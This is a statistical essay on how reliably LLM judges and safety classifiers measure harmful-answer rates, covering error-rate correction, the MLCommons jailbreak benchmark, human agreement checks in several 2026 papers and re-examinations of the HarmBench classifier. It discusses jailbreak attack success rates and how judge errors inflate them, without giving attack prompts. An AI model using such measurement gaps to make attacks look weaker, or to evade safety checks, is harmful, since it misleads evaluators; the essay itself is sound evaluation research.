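x = (y + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

For the reference system in the first row, this gives (0.108 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.01, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

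The correction can be large even for a fairly accurate classifier. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLCommons evaluator for answers to prompts that combine an image with text. Compared with human labels, it missed 5.5 per cent of the harmful answers and flagged 9.0 per cent of the safe ones. The evaluator labelled 16.75 per cent of the answers from five models as violating. If its error rates were the same for those models, the true rate was about 9.1 per cent, and nearly half of the flags were false alarms.

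Recall and specificity have to be estimated from a sample of labelled answers, and when harm is rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the observed rate is 10.8 per cent and the true recall and specificity are both 0.90, which gives a corrected rate of 1 per cent. An evaluator who estimates specificity at 0.91 gets 2.2 per cent instead, and one who estimates it at 0.89 gets −0.3 per cent, which is impossible. Errors of this size are common, since the standard error with 900 labelled safe answers is one percentage point. Estimating recall at 0.85 only changes the corrected rate to 1.07 per cent.

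The reason is that the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the observed rate and the false-alarm rate. Collecting more answers from the target model makes the observed rate more precise, but not the false-alarm rate. To estimate a true rate of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, an evaluator would need human labels on about 21,600 safe answers if the specificity is 0.90, or about 1,900 if it is 0.99. These figures account only for the uncertainty in specificity.

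A weak classifier makes the problem worse because the formula divides by Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, since dividing by a small J magnifies every error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing, so J must be above zero.

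*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), on medical testing, notes that the estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. Researchers sometimes replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so any observed rate below 3.2 per cent was corrected to zero. But three false alarms in 94 pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 1 and 9 per cent. The researchers allowed for this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the error rates and a new sample of papers. A corrected rate of harmful answers needs the same treatment, because an interval that treats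 the error rates as exact will be far too narrow.

No correction works when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case. The study's judge, which checked automated agents that carry out transactions for customers, found only about a fifth of the known types of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. An observed rate of zero could come from flawless agents or from a judge that can't detect their failures.

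### Error rates that change with the answers

The formula also assumes that recall and specificity are the same on the answers being corrected as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this assumption judge invariance when an evaluator reuses one set of error rates for several target models. It can fail badly, as it did in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark.

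Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak benchmark compares a model's score on 1,200 ordinary AILuminate prompts with its score after MLCommons rewrites them as attacks. Goel and colleagues replaced the original ensemble evaluator with a single prompted model, partly because the ensemble was designed for settings where most answers are safe. They tested the new evaluator on 921 items with known labels, modified with each of the attack techniques. It missed 17.1 per cent of the harmful items and flagged 29.7 per cent of the safe ones as harmful.

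Across 39 models, the evaluator labelled 20.1 per cent of answers to ordinary prompts and 39.9 per cent of answers to attacks as violating. Correcting for the published error rates gives an impossible −18 per cent for ordinary prompts, so the evaluator must have raised false alarms much less often on those prompts than on the modified items.

According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model needed an observed rate of 7.7 per cent or less to be graded Very Good, and three models met this threshold on ordinary prompts. Under attack, two of the three were still graded Good, which means their observed rates were below 23.1 per cent. Rates that low would be impossible if the false-alarm rate for these two models were 29.7 per cent, so the false-alarm rate must also differ between target models.

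This weakens the benchmark's main finding, that attacks lowered the share of safe answers by 19.8 percentage points on average. If the evaluator raises more false alarms on answers to attacks, some of that drop comes from its errors. The published figures don't show how much. Goel and colleagues concede that the evaluator is less accurate than they would accept in a full release, but think its signal is stable enough for grading. MLCommons says the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and planned a version with lower error rates for early 2026.

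One way to avoid the assumption is to have people label a random sample of each target model's own answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++. It starts from the share of harmful answers in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to whether the classifier flags a larger share of the full set than of the sample. The adjustment helps only if the classifier's flags are closely related to the human labels. If 1 per cent of answers are actually harmful and the classifier has recall and specificity of 0.9, unlimited classifier labels help about as much as 7 per cent more human labels. With a specificity of 0.99, they help about as much as 73 per cent more.

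### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

A missed harm can lead a developer to unknowingly release a dangerous model. A false alarm wastes a reader's time or gives a model a worse grade than it deserves. If the classifier filters answers in real time, a false alarm also blocks a harmless answer. Goel and colleagues consider misses more important because they "prefer a safety default", which was one reason they chose their evaluator over four other candidates.

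The next table uses their error rates for all five and assumes that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful.

| Candidate | Misses, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17 | 267 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 85 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 11 | 683 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 39 | 116 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 37 | 164 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

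Only candidate 2 reaches a raw agreement of 0.9, but it misses 85 of the 100 harmful answers. Candidate 4 has the highest kappa, and the evaluator that MLCommons chose has the highest Youden's J.

Raw agreement counts every error equally, but an evaluator who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm can give it more weight. Candidate 2 has the lowest weighted error total if a miss counts for less than about 2.3 false alarms. Candidate 4 is best from there up to about 7, candidate 1 from 7 to about 73, and candidate 3 beyond that. These boundaries change with the share of harmful answers. An agreement score can't reflect the evaluator's weighting, because its formula and the sample determine the proportions in which it combines the two kinds of error. Evaluators therefore have to report the two error rates separately and say how they weigh them.

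The preference for avoiding misses makes most sense when people read the flagged answers and can discard the false alarms. AILuminate's scores, however, count every flag the evaluator raises, including false alarms.

### Is 0.9 the right standard?

A κ threshold of 0.9 can be far too lax for measuring rates near 0.1 per cent, AILuminate's limit for a rating of Excellent. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and safe answers, a classifier with recall and specificity of 0.95 has a κ of 0.90. It would still flag 5 per cent of the answers from a model that gave only safe answers, which is fifty times the limit. If evaluators measured κ on a sample in which one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 would need a specificity of about 0.9999 to reach the same κ. The first classifier would raise about 500 times as many false alarms as this one.

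An evaluator can set a more useful requirement by starting from the rates they expect to find. If the true rates are 1 and 3 per cent, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.3 per cent for the measured rates to differ by a factor of at least 2.5. Showing that a classifier's specificity is that high takes a lot of human labelling. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least 0.999, people would have to check about 3,000 safe answers and find no false alarms.

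When the difference between two models is large, a threshold of 0.9 is stricter than necessary. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A classifier with recall and specificity of only 0.8 would flag 26 per cent of the first model's answers and 44 per cent of the second's. With 1,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points, so there is little doubt about which model is worse. The classifier's errors could hide the difference only if its error rates varied greatly between the two models. With recall still at 0.8, for example, the models would appear equally harmful if the classifier flagged 40 per cent of the better model's safe answers and 20 per cent of the worse model's.

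## Three checks from 2026: what a reported 90 per cent agreement rests on

Researchers who use a judge often support its labels with a single figure from a small human check. Three papers from 2026 report agreement of about 90, 93 and 95 per cent. The figures come from different kinds of samples, and in one paper the judge that people checked was not one of the classifiers that decided whether answers were harmful.

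In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) test a method of training language models to refuse harmful requests, in which the models see easy examples before hard ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled all the responses. On three sets of harmful requests, it labelled 23.5 per cent of responses harmful after standard training and 9.9 per cent after the new method.

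To check the judge, the researchers drew 100 responses it had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. Two authors labelled all 200 without knowing the judge's label, which model had written the response or how that model was trained. They then settled their disagreements to give each response one label.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
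| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The judge agreed with people on 186 of 200 responses (93 per cent, κ = 0.86). In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it labelled a harmful response safe. Kumar and colleagues note this and conclude that their harm rates are "mild under-estimates".

### How precise is 93 per cent?

The Wilson interval gives the range of true agreement rates that are compatible with the sample:

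[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For agreement on 186 of 200, the interval runs from 0.89 to 0.96, so the sample doesn't show that agreement exceeds 0.9.

To show that, the lower end of the interval has to be above 0.9, which requires

n > z² × 0.9 × 0.1 / (p − 0.9)².

If 93 per cent of the labels in a sample match, about 385 responses are enough to show that true agreement is above 0.9. But a judge with a true agreement of 0.93 will score below 0.93 in about half of all samples, so an evaluator who plans for 385 responses has only about a 50 per cent chance of success. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 720 responses.

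| Agreement | Responses needed if the sample shows exactly this rate | Responses needed for an 80% chance, if this is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 3,460 | 6,900 |
| 0.92 | 865 | 1,700 |
| 0.93 | 385 | 720 |
| 0.95 | 139 | 240 |

A check on 200 responses can confirm that a very good judge exceeds 0.9, but will rarely confirm it for a judge that is only slightly above 0.9. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 100 examples as a practical minimum for testing an application at an early stage, and more where the risks are higher. With 100 examples, the judge must match the human ratings on at least 96 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.9.

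### What equal halves hide

These calculations treat the 200 responses as a random sample, but Kumar and colleagues chose 100 that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had not, so that safe responses would not dominate. That is a sensible reason, since a random sample would have contained only about 20 flagged responses if the judge flagged a tenth of them. But the 93 per cent figure therefore applies to a collection in which the judge flags half of all responses.

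To estimate agreement in the actual evaluation, each half has to count in proportion to its share of all responses. If the judge flags a share f of them, then

agreement = 0.99f + 0.87(1 − f)

recall = 0.99f / [0.99f + 0.13(1 − f)].

If the judge flags 10 per cent of responses, then out of every 1,000 it flags 100, of which 99 are harmful, and passes 900, of which 117 (13 per cent) are harmful. It therefore finds 99 of the 216 harmful responses, a recall of 46 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the sample. Agreement falls to 88 per cent and κ to 0.57.

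The 10 per cent is assumed, but it is close to the 9.9 per cent that the judge flagged after the new training method. If the rate were 23.5 per cent, as it was after standard training, recall would be 70 per cent and agreement 90 per cent.

Weighting also makes the estimates less certain, because they now depend almost entirely on the 13 misses. Finding 13 harmful responses among 100 is compatible with a true share between 8 and 21 per cent. If the judge flags 10 per cent of responses, its recall could therefore be between 34 and 59 per cent.

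Even this range may be too low. The sample includes responses from models without safety training, and the judge flagged about 85 per cent of those responses. The ones it passed are probably more likely to be harmful than the responses it passed from well-trained models, in which case the 13 per cent is too high for the well-trained models.

Another option is to assume that recall and specificity are the same for all models. If untrained models and the two training methods contribute equally, the judge flags about 39 per cent of responses overall, and its recall is about 83 per cent.

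The choice between these assumptions affects the paper's main result. Kumar and colleagues argue that the judge's misses make their improvement look smaller than it is. If recall is 83 per cent throughout, they are right, because the true rates are about 28 and 11 per cent and the gap grows from 13.6 to 16.5 percentage points. If 13 per cent of passed responses are harmful under both methods, the true rates are about 33 and 22 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 11.7 points. The new method is safer either way, but under the second assumption its harmful rate is more than twice what the paper reports. Reporting the 13 misses separately for each kind of training would help settle which assumption is right.

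### DailySafe: a random sample with unexplained disagreements

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) avoided the weighting problem by sampling at random. Their benchmark has 195 scripted conversations in which an everyday task becomes risky. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it. A model passes on safety only if it deals with the risk and gives no unsafe advice at any point. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 16 models, using a note on each conversation that describes the risk and the right response.

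The researchers then compared the judge's decisions with manual judgements on 300 of the resulting conversations. The two matched on safety in 269 (89.7 per cent), on helpfulness in 264, and on both in 261. The Wilson interval for safety runs from 0.86 to 0.93, so this sample doesn't show that agreement exceeds 0.9 either. A larger sample with the same rate wouldn't help, since 89.7 per cent is below the threshold. The interval is also slightly too narrow, because a random draw of 300 would contain only about 150 different cases, and errors on the same case are likely to be correlated.

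The paper doesn't report κ. The models' average safety score was 57 per cent, and if the judge and the people each passed about that share, κ would be about 0.79.

The paper also does not report how many of the 31 safety disagreements were harmful conversations that the judge passed. If all of them were, the average safety score should be about 47 per cent instead of 57, and if all of them were harmless conversations that the judge failed, it should be about 68. The judge's two scores tend to fail together, since 28 of the 31 conversations with a safety disagreement also had a disagreement about helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness is therefore only weak additional evidence that the judge is reliable.

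The overall agreement figure is also weak evidence for the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.65 per cent on safety and GPT-6 Sol scored 92.48 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged its own conversations. A sample of 300 contains about 19 conversations per model. Even if people had agreed with the judge on all 19 of a model's conversations, the confidence interval for agreement on that model would start at 0.83.

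Another problem is that Deng and colleagues counted the 269 matches after a manual inspection of the disagreements. If people look again only where they disagreed with the judge, any change of mind increases agreement, and they never discover the cases where they and the judge made the same mistake. If people had first matched the judge on 250 of the 300 conversations and then changed their minds on 19 of the other 50, the paper would report 269 matches. It doesn't give the number of matches before the inspection, so the size of this effect is unknown.

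### RAG-Safety-Bench: a check of a different question

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, study whether models become more harmful when they can consult documents. They put 346 harmful questions to five models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lack the answer, and with unrelated articles. This produced 6,920 responses.

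Each response received two main labels. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled it accurate if it gave the specific information in a reference answer. Three safety classifiers, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, labelled it harmful or not by majority vote.

Two annotators checked 100 of the accuracy labels. One agreed with the judge on 96 per cent (κ = 0.92) and the other on 95 per cent (κ = 0.90), and they agreed with each other at κ = 0.94. These are the highest figures in the three papers, but they cover only accuracy, which is related to harmfulness but different from it. The paper reports no comparison with human labels for harmfulness. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read accurate responses that the classifiers had passed, they found some that the classifiers should probably have flagged, often about historical events or nonviolent crimes. In others, the model gave the information and said it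 was for educational purposes only.

They did compare the classifiers with one another. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed at κ 0.66, and the other two pairs at 0.47 and 0.48. Together with the share of responses that each classifier flagged, these values imply that LlamaGuard and WildGuard gave the same label to about 90 per cent of responses, and the other pairs to about 85 per cent. The vote was two to one on about a fifth of all responses. About 60 per cent of the responses that the majority labelled harmful had only two votes for that label.

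Agreement between classifiers can't show that they are right, because they may share mistakes. But on every split vote at least one classifier is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least 6 or 7 per cent. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that the broad pattern across conditions was similar whichever classifier they used. This makes their comparisons between conditions more reliable than the harm rates themselves.

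In their check of a third kind of label, human raters revealed a flaw in the options given to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge sorted refusals by reason, and its agreement with the raters on 100 examples was only κ = 0.71 to 0.73. In almost every disagreement, the raters thought that the response was not a refusal. Some models had apologised for lacking information and then answered anyway, but the judge could choose only between kinds of refusal, so a better judge would have made the same mistakes.

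### How to design a sound check

Six precautions would have prevented most of these problems. The last column of the table refers to the accuracy check, because people did not check the harm labels.

| Precaution | Error it prevents | Kumar and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind raters | People copy the judge's label | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
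| Held-out set | Tuning the judge to the test inflates its score | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sampling weights | The sample's mix distorts agreement and recall | No | Not needed | No |
| Results by harm category | A good average hides a blind spot | No | No | No |
| Intervals | Readers take a lucky sample for proof | No | No | No |
| Repeat for a new judge | Evaluators credit a new judge with the old one's accuracy | Compared four judges | No | No |

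The case for blind raters is strong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by a language model and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. The effect may be smaller for experts who label harm, because this task was subjective and the raters were crowd workers, but even a much smaller effect could lift a judge over a threshold of 0.9.

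Blind raters also make mistakes, and a second look can correct them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how texts reveal attributes of their speakers, found that people labelling large batches overlooked many examples that a model caught. Its annotators therefore make their own judgement before seeing the model's. Evaluators of safety classifiers can do the same if they report agreement from the first round and re-examine some matches as well as the disagreements.

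A held-out set consists of labelled responses that nobody used to choose the judge, write its prompt or set its threshold. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 200 responses, and each has a true agreement rate of 0.90. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.93 on average by luck. Testing that prompt on new responses removes this advantage.

Sampling weights let evaluators keep the benefits of oversampling flagged responses. They need only record how many responses the judge flagged and passed in the whole evaluation. They can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by dividing them differently. With the error pattern that Kumar and colleagues found and a tenth of responses flagged, labelling 100 flagged and 100 passed responses gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on agreement. Labelling 40 flagged and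 160 passed responses would reduce it to under 5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the passed ones.

Results by category matter because classifiers differ in what they cover. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 17 per cent of responses in RAG-Safety-Bench, between LlamaGuard's 14 and WildGuard's 20. But on fraud and scams it flagged 0.2 per cent, while the others flagged 15 and 16. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and has no separate policy for fraud. In practice, a majority vote to flag a response in this category required both LlamaGuard and WildGuard to flag it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser publish these flag rates, but only human labels could show how many harmful responses each classifier missed.

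If recall is about 0.9, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 labelled harmful responses in each category. If the 200 responses that Kumar and colleagues checked had followed the mix of categories in their benchmarks, about 24 would have been about malware and only 4 about child sexual abuse.

Kumar et al. and Deng et al. give a spread for their harm or safety scores, but it reflects only variation between training or evaluation runs, not the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that evaluators say which sources of randomness their intervals cover and report the judge's recall and specificity, with intervals, separately for each target model.

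The paper gives an example of why this separation matters. Its judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, with a Youden's J of 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error rates for both made it appear 33 points less accurate (interval 19 to 49).

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the model it grades. Kumar and colleagues ran four judges on their 200 responses with the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91, Llama-Guard-2 on 84.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82. The top two differ by only four responses, but the range shows that a newer or larger model is not automatically a better judge. Commey warns that providers sometimes update models without announcing a new version, so evaluators should record the exact version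 they used. A new kind of output also needs a new check, even if the judge stays the same.

Evaluators can repeat the check for a new judge without collecting new human labels, by running the judge on responses they have already labelled. If they chose those responses by the old judge's verdicts, they still have to apply the old weights. But each time they pick a judge because it did best on that set, the set becomes a less independent test, and they need to add fresh responses.

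## The HarmBench classifier: validated, then re-examined

HarmBench is a public benchmark that measures the attack success rate, which is how often attempts to make a language model comply with a harmful request succeed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark together with a safety classifier that decides which attempts succeeded, and other researchers have since used the classifier. The classifier's developers reported 93 per cent agreement with human raters. Later researchers measured 90 per cent on almost the same answers, 83 per cent on a sample from another benchmark, and as little as 45 per cent on answers that another classifier had already flagged.

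Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to reproduce GPT-4's labels. They had people label about 600 answers and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels closely matched the human majority. Next they collected 10,000 to 15,000 other answers from chat models and had both GPT-4 and their classifier label them. They added the answers on which the two disagreed to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated these steps 15 times. Anyone can run the resulting classifier, and it stays the same, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a commercial model such as GPT-4.

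Under HarmBench's criteria, an answer is harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the attempt fails, for example because its code contains errors. Vague or very short answers don't count, nor do answers that only discuss the request.

The classifier disagreed with the human labels on 41 answers, an agreement of 93.2 per cent. GPT-4 reached 88.4 per cent with instructions from an earlier study, and a simple search for stock refusal phrases reached 69.9 per cent. The Wilson interval for the classifier's true agreement is 0.91 to 0.95, so it passes a threshold of 0.9 for raw agreement. If half of the answers are harmful, κ is about 0.86, which would not pass the same threshold.

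However, Mazeika and colleagues used these answers to tune GPT-4's instructions and tracked the classifier's accuracy on them through the 15 rounds, so they were not a held-out set, which may have raised the final figure. They also picked equal numbers of flagged and passed answers, as Kumar and colleagues did, so the 93 per cent applies to a set in which the classifier flags about half the answers. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven too, because only the classifier's instructions contained HarmBench's criteria. The paper's appendix has a heading for agreement between the human raters but no figure under it, so readers can't tell whether 93 per cent is close to the best any classifier could reach.

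### One set of answers, four success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reran the classifier on 596 answers from the same validation set and compared its labels with the majority vote of three human raters. Gao also tried three small general models as judges, each given a short instruction to decide whether the answer complied with the harmful request. Gao's figures imply that the human raters labelled 270 of the answers harmful, a success rate of 45.3 per cent. The last three columns of the table are also derived from those figures.

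| Judge | Precision | Recall | Raw agreement | κ | Success rate by this judge | Success rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 7 of the 270 harmful answers but flagged 52 of the 326 safe ones. The prompted judges missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful answers, though all except Phi-3.5-mini flagged few safe ones. A researcher could therefore report a success rate of 53 per cent or 3 per cent for the same answers, depending on the judge.

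The classifier made 59 errors in Gao's test and 41 in the original. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but its labels matched the benchmark's stored labels on 98.7 per cent of the answers, so compression can explain at most 8 of the 18 extra errors. Gao doesn't discuss the rest.

The low recall of the prompted judges is weak evidence about larger models. Gao's judges had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the wording may have caused some of the misses. GPT-4o-mini found 88 per cent of the harmful responses in the sample that Kumar and colleagues checked. But newer judges can also disagree widely. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave three newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters the same instructions and answers, and the success rate for one attack ranged from 6 to 88 per cent depending on the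 judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a search for refusal phrases rated one set of results 100 per cent successful, a model judge rated it 50 per cent, and an informal manual review rated it about 42 per cent.

Davis and colleagues narrowed the range from 82 points to 12 by splitting the judgement into steps. First, a model sees only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. A model then compares this reconstruction with the original request and with similar decoys. The method misses some harmful answers that give too little detail to reconstruct a request, which Davis and colleagues accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

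### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends that researchers also report the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision, to remove false alarms from the count. This lowers the HarmBench classifier's estimate from 52.9 per cent to 44.1, close to the 45.3 per cent that people found. But it also lowers Phi-3.5-mini's estimate, which was already too low, from 36.2 per cent to 29.4. Gao acknowledges that the method can't correct for low recall.

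The reason is that the product counts only answers that are both harmful and flagged:

success rate × precision = true rate × recall.

Dividing by recall as well would give the true rate, but only for the answers used to measure precision and recall. Precision depends on how common harm is, so researchers can't apply the same figure to a safer model. Suppose a target model gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time, and the HarmBench classifier has the error rates Gao measured. The classifier would flag 20 per cent of the answers, with a precision of 0.24. Multiplying that 20 per cent by the published precision of 0.835 would give 17 per cent, more than three times the true rate.

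Rogan and Gladen's correction avoids this problem by using recall and specificity instead of precision, but it works only if both rates stay the same on the new answers.

### An audit of flagged answers

Distribution shift occurs when the answers in an evaluation differ from those in the validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of it in tests of a model's safeguards. First, an attack can distort the way a model writes, so that its answers look unlike the classifier's training examples. Second, target models differ in style, so a classifier that works on one model's answers may do worse on another's. Third, some topics are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

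A shift in the mix of answers can lower a classifier's accuracy even if it is as good as before on each kind of answer. Suppose it is right on 96 per cent of clear answers and 60 per cent of muddled ones. It would score 94 per cent on a validation set where 5 per cent of the answers are muddled, but only 78 per cent in an evaluation where half are.

To measure such effects, Schwinn and colleagues tested 100 HarmBench requests with five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest method submits the request unchanged. A classifier from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, scored all the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers through a commercial service for the other 4,272. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

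They then compared the human labels with those of four classifiers: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison they drew 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and target model. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The four classifiers' average accuracy was 57 per cent according to the paper's text, but 53 per cent according to a figure caption.

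On answers to unchanged requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent for Gemma 27B. The requests came from HarmBench itself and the classifier's training covered all of them, so unfamiliar topics can't explain these errors. How hard each attack was to judge also changed with the target model, and no attack was always the hardest. An evaluator who has measured a classifier's accuracy separately for each attack and each model therefore still doesn't know its accuracy for a particular attack on a particular model.

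A classifier can be inaccurate because its threshold is too high or too low, even if it ranks answers well. Schwinn and colleagues ruled this out with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

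These errors inflate success rates most when an attack collects many answers to each request. Researchers usually count the attack as successful on a request if the classifier flags at least one answer. If a classifier wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, and an attack collects 1,000 safe answers to a request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied success rates by precision, several fell sharply. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate before this correction had the lowest after it.

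They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a fifth of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 20 per cent chance that the attack succeeded, and ten give an 89 per cent chance. But errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

### How much the audit proves

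StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged every answer in the audit's sample, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that make up most of an evaluation and that almost any classifier labels correctly. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and another classifier is right on 55 of these and on 98 per cent of the other 900. That classifier agrees with people on 94 per cent of all the answers but on only 55 per cent of the flagged ones. HarmBench's 93 per cent and the audit's 57 per cent can therefore both be correct.

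The selection also makes the other classifiers' task unusually hard. If they rely on the same features as StrongREJECT's classifier, such as harmful vocabulary and the absence of a refusal, those features no longer separate harmful answers from harmless ones, because nearly every answer in the sample has them. A classifier could therefore score near chance on this sample and still perform well on a random one.

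Still, a success rate counts flagged answers, so wrongly flagged answers inflate it, and the audit is strong evidence about those errors. It can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT's classifier missed, because nobody labelled the answers that classifier didn't flag. For the other four classifiers, the audit gives precision only among answers that StrongREJECT's classifier also flagged.

Schwinn and colleagues seem to have swapped two percentages. They write that 78 per cent of the labelled answers were harmful and 22 per cent harmless, but they count 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes the harmful share 22 per cent. They also report that the number of answers falls with each step from 1 to 5 on the harm scale, which supports the counts. The difference matters because, if the counts are right, nearly four in five of the flags that people checked were false alarms.

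Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The audit's harmful grades include 3, which means that the model gave some relevant information with serious caveats or incomplete instructions. HarmBench excludes vague and minimal answers, so its classifier may correctly label some of these answers as not harmful by its own standard and still be marked wrong in the audit. At least a third of the harmful answers got a 3, since it was the most common of the three harmful grades. A stricter definition might improve the classifiers' accuracy, but it would also turn more of StrongREJECT's flags into false alarms, so the broad definition doesn't explain the inflated success rates.

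The human labels are another source of error. Hired labellers had to pass a quiz of ten examples. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the labels on whether the answer was harmful. With a sample that small, the true agreement could be from about 88 to 98 per cent. If labellers got 5 per cent of both kinds of answer wrong, about a fifth of the "harmful" labels would be mistaken, because harmless answers were much more common. About a tenth of all labels in the balanced set would then be wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score only 90 per cent. But errors on this scale can't explain a score of 57. If they were unrelated to the classifiers' errors, correcting them would raise that score only to about 59.

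The figures for single combinations of attack and target model are less certain. The balanced set has about 137 answers per combination, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the gap between 45 and 58 per cent could be much smaller or larger. The four classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a large general model like those used for grading in the 2026 studies. It is not known whether such a model would do better on these answers.

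### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often combine several classifiers, hoping that one will catch another's errors. If three classifiers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same answers, the vote is always unanimous but still right only 80 per cent of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether unanimity is a sign of accuracy. For each answer, they took the share p of the classifiers that flagged it and calculated

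concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four classifiers, the score is 1 if all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For each of the 100 requests, Schwinn and colleagues averaged the score over the answers and compared this average with the classifiers' average accuracy. They found no reliable relation between the two. On several requests, the classifiers agreed almost perfectly with one another but were usually wrong.

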